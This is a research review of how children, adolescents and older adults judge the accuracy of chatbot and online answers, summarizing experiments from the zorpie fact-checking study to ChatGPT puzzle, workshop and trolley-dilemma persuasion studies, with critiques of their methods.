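Children who doubt an answer can also look for evidence, but most selective-trust experiments don't let them. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd measured how much evidence 122 children aged four to seven wanted before they accepted a claim.

In the first experiment, 60 children judged 12 statements about animals in an e-book. All 12 were true for half of the children, but the other half heard four false ones, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes", next to a picture of an ordinary zebra. The e-book then introduced aliens called "zorpies", with the claim that all of them had exactly three eyes under their glasses. Twenty zorpies in sunglasses appeared on the screen. Children had to check at least one by tapping it to remove its glasses, and could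 check as many more as they liked before deciding.

Children who had heard some false statements checked an average of 6.6 of the 20 zorpies, compared with 2.2 for children who had heard only true ones. Some children who had heard false statements checked only a few and others checked all 20, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers reduced the influence of the highest counts.

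All the zorpies had three eyes, so the extra checking made no difference to the right answer, but it would matter if the claim were false. If 2 of the 20 zorpies had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two at random would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues ran simulations based on each child's actual number of checks and found the same advantage for children who had heard false statements.

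In the second experiment, 62 children heard the statements as search results in different voices, with the share of false ones varying from 0% to 80%. The more false statements children had heard, the more zorpies they checked. Older children, especially the seven-year-olds, adjusted their checking more than younger ones. The first experiment, which had no seven-year-olds, found no effect of age.

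In the two experiments, 115 of the 122 children accepted the true claim about zorpies, so most of those who checked longer still reached the right conclusion. In the second experiment, at least 60% of the statements heard by each of the four children who rejected the claim had been false. This might be an early sign of excessive doubt, but four children are too few to tell.

Orticio and colleagues made the errors as easy to detect as possible, and write that children probably won't become more careful after errors they can't detect. A chatbot that is usually right, and sounds the same when it is wrong, may therefore have the same effect as the e-book with no false statements. A child who heard a wrong dosing interval for Halvorin would have no picture to contradict it, and would need more than a tap on the screen to check it. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who did not work on the study,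 points out in Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* that nobody has shown whether the effect lasts or extends to other subjects.

### Whether a confident answer is hard to undo

Celeste Kidd, one of the zorpie researchers, made a more pessimistic argument with Abeba Birhane in 2023. They note that people consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to a new belief. A confident answer removes both their uncertainty and their curiosity. They then give less weight to later evidence, so even a clear correction may fail. Human speakers often hesitate or say "I think", but Kidd and Birhane argue that generative models give no such signals. Hearing the same false claim again strengthens the belief. They expect children to be especially vulnerable because children know less and more readily treat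 technology as human.

Separate experiments support several of these steps. Kidd and Birhane cite research in which children learned better from a person who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. They also cite work showing that repetition makes people believe a false statement more strongly, even if it contradicts something they know, and that people become less curious as they become more certain.

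None of the studies described here gave children a false answer from a chatbot, corrected it, and later checked which answer they believed. Such a study would need comparison groups of adults and of children who heard the same answer from a person. A child could stop trusting a chatbot and still believe what it told her earlier. Flanagan and colleagues measured whether children followed the partner's next suggestion, but not whether they forgot the false word they had just learned.

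Current models sometimes decline to answer, so the claim about missing signals of doubt is now too strong. Evidence is mixed on whether children trust machines more when they see them as human. The Psychologist describes earlier research concluding that young children need to see a robot as having a mind before they trust what it tells them. Geng and colleagues found that children's beliefs about a voice assistant's agency helped explain how much they trusted it. In the guessing game, however, children trusted the robot more if they thought it knew the answers to many questions, but not if they thought it could think for itself. If beliefs about a machine's knowledge matter more, making a chatbot sound less human might do little to protect a child who thinks it knows everything.

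### Weak answers that sound right

A chatbot's errors are rarely as obvious as a zebra with red and green stripes. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler flaw with 310 children aged four to six. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated the question. When the question was how fish breathe underwater, the good explanation described gills taking oxygen from the water, while the circular one was that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land.

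An experimenter read children a good explanation and a circular one, attributing one to a voice assistant they knew, such as Alexa, and the other to another child or a teacher. The children preferred to ask the assistant, and more of them favored its explanations than those of the child or the teacher. They tended to rate the assistant "very good" at explaining even when all its explanations were circular, but rated the teacher well only for good explanations.

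The quality of the explanations somewhat affected the children's judgments. More of them favored the assistant over the teacher when the assistant gave the better explanations. When the teacher gave the better ones, children were evenly split on who was better at answering science questions. Six-year-olds favored the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because each child heard about a familiar device but saw only a picture of an unknown teacher or child. The result also doesn't show that children would accept a false explanation, because a circular explanation isn't false. But a circular explanation resembles a typical chatbot error in that it is fluent and on topic, and a listener has to think about the content to notice the problem. Children who quickly stop trusting a robot for calling a ball a shoe might not react to this kind of weakness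 at all.

Checking a source's past accuracy can also fail with a chatbot. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), elementary and middle school pupils used a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs. They generally trusted it, and some tested it with questions they could already answer. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but the facts a child already knows are often widely published, and language models usually get those right. A chatbot could pass every test a seven-year-old can devise about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and then invent an answer to a much harder question, such as the name of a fossil in her local museum.

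### Studies that involve chatbots

Research on how children judge chatbots is recent and mostly unfinished. Several projects come from Lauren Girouard-Hallam's group at the University of Michigan. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time and another adult over a chatbot 60% of the time. The youngest were only a little older than the children who preferred Alexa to a teacher, but these questions were about their own bodies rather than rain or airplanes. Some children said that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but can't have experiences or feel sympathy.

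This preference would protect a child only if an adult were available to ask. It also doesn't show whether the child would notice a wrong answer. Bakhtiari and Girouard, in *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, are testing this by showing children of the same ages two statements and asking which speaker made an error. With 149 of a planned 288 responses collected, younger children were finding fewer of the errors. But the errors appear to be grammatical, and chatbots rarely make those. A child who missed them might know less grammar but be no more likely to believe a false fact.

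*Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (Sneller and Girouard-Hallam, 2025) describes a planned study in which 216 children aged 7 to 14 would judge answers to health-related science questions from a person or a chatbot. Data collection had not yet begun. On the podcast Parenting Understood (2025), Girouard-Hallam said that children's trust in technology over people peaks at around seven to ten and then declines. If so, the ages at which children most trust technology are mostly above those in the robot experiments.

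In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had children build chatbots with real language models. The youngest were 76 second and third graders, who turned their toys into talking characters and could set how confident each one sounded. The low setting produced phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and the high setting produced direct statements. None of the 44 characters analyzed had the low setting, and about two thirds had the high one. High school students chose less confident settings for their chatbots.

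The younger children may have thought that a trustworthy machine should sound sure of itself, or "confidence" may have seemed like a good quality in a toy. The researchers did not interview this age group. The high school students also took a different course, online, so age may not explain the difference. Adults who rate chatbot answers also prefer plain statements to hedged ones.

*AI just keeps guessing* (2025) used visual puzzles to help children find reasoning errors by generative AI. It cites earlier research in which how well children aged 8 to 13 judged AI-generated content depended heavily on their age and what they already knew. Puzzles are useful for teaching because a child can see whether the pieces fit, a check that most questions children ask a chatbot don't provide. Harvard LearnLab's *Science and Curiosity with AI* invites families to a study in which children ask an app,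 Curio the Catbot, their own questions several times a week for two weeks. The invitation mentions interviews about what children think of AI, but no test of whether they notice when Curio is wrong.

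## Whether adolescents catch wrong answers

By about age 11, children can read and judge a chatbot's answers, so researchers can test them with real ChatGPT output instead of robots that call a ball a shoe. ChatGPT's errors are harder to spot and closer to those a pupil would meet while doing homework. The experiments and workshops described here can show that adolescents accept bad answers, but none gave adults the same task, so they can't show that adolescents accept more of them than other people do.

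### Eight puzzles with ChatGPT's advice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of high school eight math puzzles from a competition for seventh and eighth graders. A screenshot of ChatGPT's solution appeared under each puzzle. The researchers chose four correct solutions and four that looked trustworthy but contained errors a careful reader could find. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four others.

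Pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. All but two accepted at least one wrong answer. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, 19 of the 36 pupils accepted ChatGPT's answer even though its working gave one object a weight of −200 grams.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually did not find the right one. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then picked the correct one 22 times, or 32%. Choosing at random from the four options would give 25%. Many pupils may have been suspicious of ChatGPT's answer without finding the mistake.

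Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes from quick, shallow thinking. However, slower pupils also rejected more of the right answers. The two correlations suggest that these pupils doubted ChatGPT more in general, not that they were better at telling when it was wrong.

The participants were 18 or 19 years old, the same age as the youngest people in some of the experiments on adults, so the results may not apply to a twelve-year-old. The results also don't suggest that older teenagers are unusually easy to mislead, because the US adults who used the fictional chatbot Theta agreed with 68% to 83% of its wrong answers, depending on what accompanied the answers. The adults were asked very different questions, so these percentages don't show that they were worse judges than the teenagers.

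### Answers that look complete

A bad answer can also be too vague to be useful. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 would notice such answers. The pupils used ChatGPT 3.5 to investigate six science problems and rated how much each reply helped them understand the problem. The researchers separately sorted the replies into clear explanations and weak ones, which were vague, circular or limited to an isolated fact.

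Pupils rated 75.9% of the clear explanations and 71.4% of the weak ones as useful. Their average *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart, was 0.07. A person who accepts both kinds equally often scores zero, and the pupils' average was too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked follow-up questions.

These figures may understate how perceptive the pupils were. The researchers counted the middle point of the three-point rating scale as "useful", although it described the reply as general or incomplete. A pupil who chose it may have noticed that something was missing. A weak reply was also not necessarily false, so the experiment doesn't measure how often pupils believe false statements.

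Pupils who were more confident in their knowledge of a topic were worse at telling good replies from weak ones. This is a correlation, and the pupils rated their own knowledge, but it is a reason to doubt that feeling familiar with a subject helps people spot weak replies.

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, asked pupils why they believed wrong answers. They showed 26 middle school girls in the United States screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong. The girls judged the wrong answers to be "correct" 59% of the time.

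The most convincing error was a set of instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. About 73% of the girls thought it was right, partly because it had numbered steps. More than half accepted an incorrect list of machine learning papers. One girl pointed out that the list included dates and years.

The third error was in a long multiplication. Some girls trusted the result because ChatGPT had shown its working, or because they assumed it could do anything a calculator could. But the working also made the answer easier to check. In one group, a few girls noticed a problem and redid the calculation, and others copied them. In that group, 36% accepted the answer, compared with 67% in the other group, where few tried the calculation themselves. Explanations made adults agree with Theta more often, but these girls' reactions suggest that working through an explanation can also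 help readers find an error.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school whose math practice counted toward their grades. Some classes practiced with a chatbot based on GPT-4, while others had only their books and notes. The researchers did not plant any errors in the chatbot's answers, but when they asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

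Overall, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the work, estimates that the chatbot would raise scores by about 36 percentage points on a problem it always got right and lower them by about 9 points on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong. If pupils had caught every error and then solved the problem themselves, they should have done about as well as pupils without the chatbot. They probably missed many of the errors, even though their grades depended on the answers.

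These pupils later took an exam without the chatbot and scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with books and notes. Bastani and colleagues attribute this mainly to pupils letting the chatbot do the work rather than to its errors, which means accurate answers can also harm learning.

### What adolescents mean by trust

Most pupils do not seem to believe that chatbots know everything, a belief that might lead them to accept wrong answers. For *Almighty ChatGPT?*, Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 870 gifted pupils in grades 6 to 8. The share who thought of generative AI as all-knowing was 20% in 2023 and 16% in 2024. However, when the researchers followed individual pupils from one year to the next, they found no overall change, despite a year of news about AI and more chances to use it.

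Some pupils did change their minds, most often those who scored higher on intelligence and enjoyed effortful thinking. In one of the experiments described earlier, adults who enjoyed effortful thinking less were also easier to persuade. All the pupils were gifted, so the misconception may be more common among other pupils of the same age.

Pupils who know that chatbots make mistakes may still blame themselves for a wrong answer. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) describes Chinese middle school pupils who had received made-up references for essays. One had found that answers about less common topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy were often distorted or invented. The theory of one-time facts predicts more errors on such topics. Most of the pupils kept using chatbots, and many thought the errors came from how they had asked.

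If a chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers, one pupil would start a new chat and rephrase the question. This can help, because the model no longer receives its earlier mistakes as input. But the new answer may also be wrong, and a pupil who blames the wording of the question has little reason to doubt it.

Children may call a chatbot "trustworthy" for reasons other than accuracy. Ozturk and colleagues had children build their own chatbots, and pupils aged 10 to 13 designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One of these pupils built one chatbot for science and another to give false information, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did their jobs well. The researchers attribute this view to some of the children, but this pupil is the only clear example they quote.

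Another pupil made the chatbot that was supposed to be wrong sound very confident, and gave a school chatbot medium confidence so that it would accept corrections. This pupil clearly understood that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. A survey asking both pupils whether they trusted chatbots could easily fail to measure what they understood about accuracy.

The few comparisons between adolescents and adults are limited because they rely on what people say about themselves. In *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 22% of adolescents reported at least occasionally asking AI for advice on how to behave, compared with 12% of their parents. Adolescents may therefore see more bad advice, but the survey did not test whether they were more likely to believe it.

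Reported trust does not consistently rise or fall with age. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reviews research in which people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did. But younger adults trusted several other kinds of system, including self-driving cars and a customer service chatbot, less than older adults did.

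### Distrust and discernment

A lesson about chatbots' errors can make pupils distrust everything a chatbot writes without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have to test pupils on both kinds of answer to distinguish the two effects.

Before the puzzles in the Estonian experiment, 19 of the pupils read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write good prompts and what kinds of mistakes it makes, with screenshots of real errors. The text also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong. The other 17 pupils read only a short general introduction to ChatGPT.

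Pupils who read the full text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for pupils who read only the introduction, but this difference was not statistically significant. The full-text readers also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the other group, a significant difference. Overall, the full-text readers made the right decision about whether to use ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other group.

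The experiment was too small to show that the text doesn't help pupils reject wrong answers. Each pupil saw only four wrong answers, and individual results varied widely. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise. A modest benefit of 5 or 10 points is well within that range. The researchers would have needed about 250 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point fall.

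The apparent harm is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who rushed through the longer text, which may have left that group with more patient readers.

The researchers doubt that the text made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general, because general distrust should also have led pupils to accept fewer wrong answers. But pupils did accept slightly fewer wrong answers, and the interval includes a fall as large as the one for right answers, so general distrust remains a plausible explanation.

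Pupils also had little chance to use what they had read. The text advised them to ask the same question several times, request the reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but they saw only screenshots and couldn't ask follow-up questions. They could only solve the puzzle themselves or look for a mistake in the working. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment with a simulated AI system, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Short texts may therefore work for some people or tasks.

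### Showing pupils real errors

Seeing a chatbot make mistakes may be more memorable than reading that it makes them. After Solyst and colleagues revealed which screenshots were wrong, the girls could more easily think of drawbacks to using ChatGPT. One girl asked, if ChatGPT couldn't even multiply, "why should we trust it with medical questions?"

The researchers see this change as disillusionment that gave the girls a more realistic view of ChatGPT. Caution about medical advice is sensible, but a failed multiplication is poor evidence about a model's medical answers, because a model may be bad at long sums and still give the correct usual dose of a common painkiller. The researchers did not test the girls on new right and wrong answers, so the girls may have become better at telling them apart or only more suspicious. Their doubts were also limited to current systems, and soon afterward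 some of them suggested using generative AI to cure cancer and end world hunger.

In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), 109 Greek 16-year-olds spent three days of lessons asking ChatGPT-5 factual questions that it was known to get wrong, looking up the correct answers, and then searching for mistakes on a topic of their choice. In interviews with 36 of them, many said they now preferred to ask about subjects they already knew, where they could judge the answer. Seven still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT and did not question its answers.

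Asking only about familiar subjects is more selective than distrusting everything, but it keeps pupils from using a chatbot to learn about something they don't know, which is often why they use one. It may also protect them less than they expect, because the French pupils who felt most knowledgeable were worse at recognizing weak replies. Sivenas had no comparison group and did not test whether pupils caught more errors afterward, so the interviews show only what pupils said they would do.

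The interviews also suggest that pupils can misunderstand a warning they have read. Twenty-one of the 36 pupils worried about accuracy, and all of these had seen the notice under ChatGPT's input box that it can make mistakes. Twenty of them thought the notice might refer to mathematical calculations rather than false facts.

### A workshop with practice

The most encouraging results come from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not, all in grades 8 and 9. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and pupils practiced predicting whether a question would get a good reply, judging the reply and improving the question.

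Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the suggested questions were complete, while the other three left out information the chatbot needed and tended to produce generic replies. The table compares the pupils' choices with the results of the Estonian text.

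| Lesson | What pupils accepted | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian text | ChatGPT's right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Estonian text | ChatGPT's wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| French workshop | Complete suggested questions | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| French workshop | Incomplete suggested questions | 66.7% | 51.5% |

The gap between how often pupils accept good and bad material is a rough measure of discernment. The Estonian pupils who read the full text had a narrower gap, at about 14 percentage points instead of 25. The French pupils who had attended the workshop had a wider gap, as a successful lesson should produce, at about 23 points instead of 13. However, the French difference was not statistically significant, and Puppart and Aru did not test the Estonian one.

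Other results from the workshop are stronger. Pupils who had attended asked a follow-up after 59.2% of incomplete questions, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. Those who attended also distinguished more clearly between replies to complete and incomplete questions when judging whether the chatbot was correct. Their own final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, slightly higher than the other pupils' 10.3.

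Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have made pupils more willing to act on their doubts, rather than better at noticing problems. That would still be useful, since few pupils in the earlier French study asked any follow-up questions. The two groups' answers to questionnaires about AI, including whether they found its answers reliable, were unrelated to their final scores. A school that assessed such a lesson by asking pupils how much they trust chatbots could therefore miss its effect.

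The groups may have differed from the start, because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the benefits would last longer than two days or appear in other schools. It is also unclear which part of the workshop helped. The workshop lasted two hours and included practice, while the Estonian pupils spent about four minutes reading. During the workshop's test, pupils could also use what they had learned by rewriting a question or asking another.

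The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the test mostly involved incomplete replies, not confident false ones. A fifteen-year-old who had attended might notice that he had asked about Halvorin without saying whether he had the adult medicine or the children's syrup, and add that detail. If the chatbot still answered "four hours", he would need to read the leaflet to find out it was wrong.

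## Whether older adults are more easily misled

None of the studies of adolescents gave adults the same task. Researchers have compared older and younger adults, but mostly with websites and news rather than chatbot answers. The results seem to conflict. Older people visit more unreliable websites, but in experiments they usually tell true news from false at least as well as younger people do.

### Visits to unreliable health websites

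Ben Lyons and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 1,059 US adults for four weeks and surveyed them partway through. They published the results in *Nature Aging* in February 2026, and the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* describes their methods. Participants opened about 9 million web addresses, including 500,000 YouTube videos. The researchers found 1,055 websites with health content among these addresses and rated 78 of them low-credibility.

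Only 13% of participants visited any of the 78 sites, and those visits were 3% of all health-related browsing. Exposure rose with age and was highest among people over 60. Older adults look up health information more often, which would raise their exposure even if they chose sites as carefully as everyone else, but low-credibility sites also made up a larger share of their health browsing. On YouTube, older adults watched less, but a higher proportion of what they watched came from low-credibility sources, according to HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age* (2026).

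The top 10% of participants made more than three quarters of the visits to low-credibility sites. This needn't mean that a few people were very heavy users, because only 13% of participants visited any such site. If they had all made the same number of visits, the top 10% of participants would still have made 10 out of every 13, or 77%. The more useful finding is that most people never visited such a site. Lyons stresses that this is true of older people too, although the exceptions are concentrated among them.

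Visitors mostly went to the sites directly or clicked through from other low-credibility sites, and few arrived through Google or Facebook. People who already believed false health claims were more likely to visit, as were those who read low-credibility political news. The browsing data therefore partly reflect existing beliefs and can't show that the sites misled anyone.

The survey provides more direct evidence about belief. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* reports that older participants had the most trouble rating the accuracy of headlines and of claims about what causes cancer, and concludes that people over 60 are the most likely to believe misinformation. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one survey, and a much larger collection of experiments suggests the opposite.

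### Judging news in experiments

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 made 256,337 judgments about whether news headlines were true or false. They judged correctly about 68% of the time, and older participants did better than younger ones.

The researchers separated discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from a general tendency to call headlines true or false. Suppose two people each judge ten true and ten false headlines. One accepts seven true headlines and three false ones, and the other accepts five true and one false. Both are right 14 times out of 20, but the second person is more cautious and would look like the better judge on a test that used only false headlines.

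Older participants had better discernment and were also more cautious. With a chatbot, better discernment would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, while caution alone would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

These results are weak evidence about very old people. The participants' average age was 41, and heise online's *Meta-analysis* notes that "older" here meant ages 48 to 88. Many of these adults would count as middle-aged in other research. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who join online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age.

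Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues (2022), in *Aging in an “Infodemic”*, compared 243 adults aged 61 to 87 with 265 psychology students during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person read 12 full news articles, six real and six fake, and spent at least a minute on each. About half read articles about COVID-19, and the rest read about everyday subjects such as crime and politics. The table shows how often participants correctly told real articles from fake ones.

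| Articles | Adults 61–87 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects, real | 72% | 68% |
| Everyday subjects, fake | 85% | 83% |
| COVID-19, real | 81% | 81% |
| COVID-19, fake | 77% | 74% |

The older adults did as well as the students or slightly better in every row, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups.

Within the older group, however, accuracy on fake articles fell with age among some participants. For COVID-19 articles, it fell among those with low scores on a short reasoning test. For everyday articles, it fell among those in a more positive mood and those who followed the news most. Accuracy on real articles did not fall with age in any of these analyses.

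The University of Florida's *Aging and fake news* (2022) reports this decline at age 70 and over. The older group's average age was about 71, so roughly half would have been 70 or over. Since the group as a whole did as well as the students, either the decline was modest or people in their sixties did better than the students.

The evidence for a decline is also weaker than the evidence from the comparison with students. The researchers added the age analyses because peer reviewers asked for them, and the decline appeared only in combination with other traits. The older participants may have been unusually capable. They averaged 1.16 out of 3 on the reasoning test, about the same as the students, while older adults in an earlier study averaged 0.68. People who reason less well might show a larger or earlier decline.

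### Possible reasons for the conflict

People can visit a website without believing it, which removes much of the conflict. In an experiment, researchers ask people whether each headline is true, and usually about half of the headlines are false. At home, nobody asks them this, and they may click on a story because it is entertaining or comes from a favorite site, without considering whether it is true.

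Lyons (2026) draws on several nationally representative samples in *Misinformation and the Aging American* to argue that older Americans engage more with low-credibility content because of their circumstances and motives, not because of simple cognitive decline or an inability to recognize false claims.

Lyons says that the age difference in engagement is far larger for political content than for health content, and suggests that people find politics more entertaining and enjoy supporting their own side. If older people visited bad sites mainly because they couldn't recognize false claims, the two differences should be more alike.

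Loyalty to a political party can also affect what people believe. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested whether older people share more false political content because they are worse at telling true from false or because they favor claims that suit their own side. The researchers found greater partisan bias among older people, both in what they shared and in how they judged accuracy. Someone can therefore judge most claims well and still accept false ones about the opposing party.

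Party loyalty should matter less for many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as the dosing interval for Halvorin. But people can also hold strong beliefs about health, and those who believed false claims were more likely to visit the low-credibility health sites.

Neither motive easily explains why the older people in the browsing study were worse at rating claims about cancer. Older people might judge health claims less well than news, but the evidence for this is thin. Sultan and colleagues found that participants did about equally well on political, COVID-19 and general health headlines, though this is an average over all ages and does not show that older people had an advantage on each subject. In the Florida experiment, older adults matched the students on COVID-19 articles.

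The older people who sign up for online experiments may also be unusually capable, in which case the experiments would show an advantage that a national sample might not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results in Lyons's book came from nationally representative samples and still didn't suggest that older people were unable to detect false claims.

A decline late in life would fit both sets of results, since the 31 experiments included many middle-aged people and few very old ones. So far, the evidence for such a decline comes mainly from the exploratory findings from Florida. Motives and habits are the better-supported explanation for the website visits, but the poor ratings of cancer claims remain unexplained.

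It is also unclear how much of older adults' skill at judging news would carry over to chatbots. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see the source. A reader who has followed the news for fifty years may know which newspapers to trust, but this may help less with a chatbot, because it uses the same tone for everything and many people never open its links. Knowledge of the subject should still help. A retired pharmacist would notice that four hours was too short a gap between doses whether she read it in a newspaper or in a chatbot's answer.

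Older adults' browsing habits also do not predict whether they will see a chatbot's errors. Most visitors to the unreliable health sites went looking for them or followed links from similar sites. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to a careful reader who has never visited such a site.

### When ChatGPT argues back

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could change people's minds. They studied 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83, all in Japan. Of the students, 84% had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older adults. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted AI.

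The experiment used two versions of a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge to his death.

Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and rated the action again. The researchers had prepared the arguments in advance, so everyone who took the same side saw the same text. The table shows how many participants changed sides.

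| Dilemma | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 13 of 56 (23%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Footbridge | 18 of 56 (32%) | 30 of 74 (41%) |

The older adults' odds of changing sides were about 2.1 times the students' odds in the switch version and 1.4 times in the footbridge version, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The experiment was too small to settle the question, because the researchers estimated that a sample of this size could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.45 or more.

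Other analyses found clearer age differences in the switch version. Older adults' ratings moved significantly further than the students' did. Older adults were also more likely to change sides when the researchers accounted for intelligence, trust in AI, previous use, confidence and how hard people found the decision. In the footbridge version, there was no significant age difference in how far the ratings moved.

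Older adults were more confident in their first judgments than the students were. In the switch version, less confident people were more likely to change sides, so the older adults' confidence should have made them harder to persuade.

Lower mental ability does not fully explain the age difference either. In the footbridge version, older adults who changed sides scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test than those who didn't. In the switch version, where the age difference was larger, the researchers found no such pattern. They suggest that some older people used ChatGPT's argument to avoid the effort of working through a hard decision.

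All the participants saw a counterargument but none heard one from a person, so the results can't show whether older adults were responding to ChatGPT in particular or would have given way to anyone who argued with them. The procedure may also have led participants to think the first answer was wrong, because the experimenter reminded them of it just before showing them the opposing argument.

More importantly, these dilemmas have no correct answer, so someone who changes their mind after reading a reasonable argument has not necessarily been misled, and refusing to change it doesn't prove good judgment. A false claim about medicine is different because people can check it against a leaflet or with a pharmacist. The experiment raises the possibility that older adults are easier for a chatbot to argue out of an opinion, but it didn't test whether they would believe a false factual claim.

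### Which age group relies on AI more

Surveys of trust suggest that younger people rely more on language models. For *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), De Duro, Veltri and colleagues developed a questionnaire and gave it to 1,000 people in the United States between May and August 2024. Among the 521 who had used a language model, younger people scored higher on both emotional closeness to the models and reliance on them.

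"Reliance" here means agreeing with certain statements, not following a chatbot's answers. One of the three statements in the final reliance scale is about using language models in jobs, so a retired person might score low but still believe whatever a chatbot said about medicine. Another is that the person trusts the results overall but always has the last word. The researchers suspect that many people responded only to the first half of that statement.

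People who had never used a language model reported much less trust than users did, with an average total score of 7.4 compared with 14.6. A survey that compares trust by age among users and non-users together will therefore partly measure who has tried the technology. De Duro and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at age only among users, but older users may differ from other people their age.

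*Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment with an AI system that was not a chatbot, points in the same direction. It measured how often people changed a decision after receiving the system's advice. The likelihood of relying on the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. If the decline were steady, a seventy-year-old would be about 14 percentage points less likely to follow the advice than a thirty-year-old.

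Older adults seem to rely less on AI in one experiment and to be more easily persuaded by its arguments in another. These results are compatible, because someone who rarely consults a chatbot may still find it hard to resist a detailed argument. In the trolley experiment, neither trust in AI nor previous use predicted who would change their minds, so surveys of trust may be a poor way to identify people who are easily misled.

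### A month with a voice assistant

For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon smart speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks to study how they dealt with errors in daily life, which hour-long experiments can't show. A recorder beside each speaker started when the speaker's blue light came on and kept running for ten seconds after the exchange ended, so it captured what people said when something went wrong.

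The most common problem was that the assistant, Alexa, misunderstood what the person wanted. It handled natural speech poorly and made no allowance for people forgetting things, such as the right command. Attempts to correct an error often failed to address the original misunderstanding and led to more errors.

In the third week, the researchers added a version that answered questions using ChatGPT-3.5. It handled conversation better, though participants needed time to learn how to use it. The model is now very old, and the researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

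Alexa's misunderstandings were often easy to notice. A person who asks about the weather and gets a song knows something has gone wrong. When a language model understands the question but gives a fluent, false answer, the user gets no such warning. Better conversational ability could therefore make an assistant easier to use while removing the obvious failures that lead people to doubt it. The study didn't test this and had no younger comparison group.

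### The missing experiment

Very few studies have compared which chatbot answers older and younger people believe when both groups see the same right and wrong ones. None of the experiments on adults described earlier reported this comparison.

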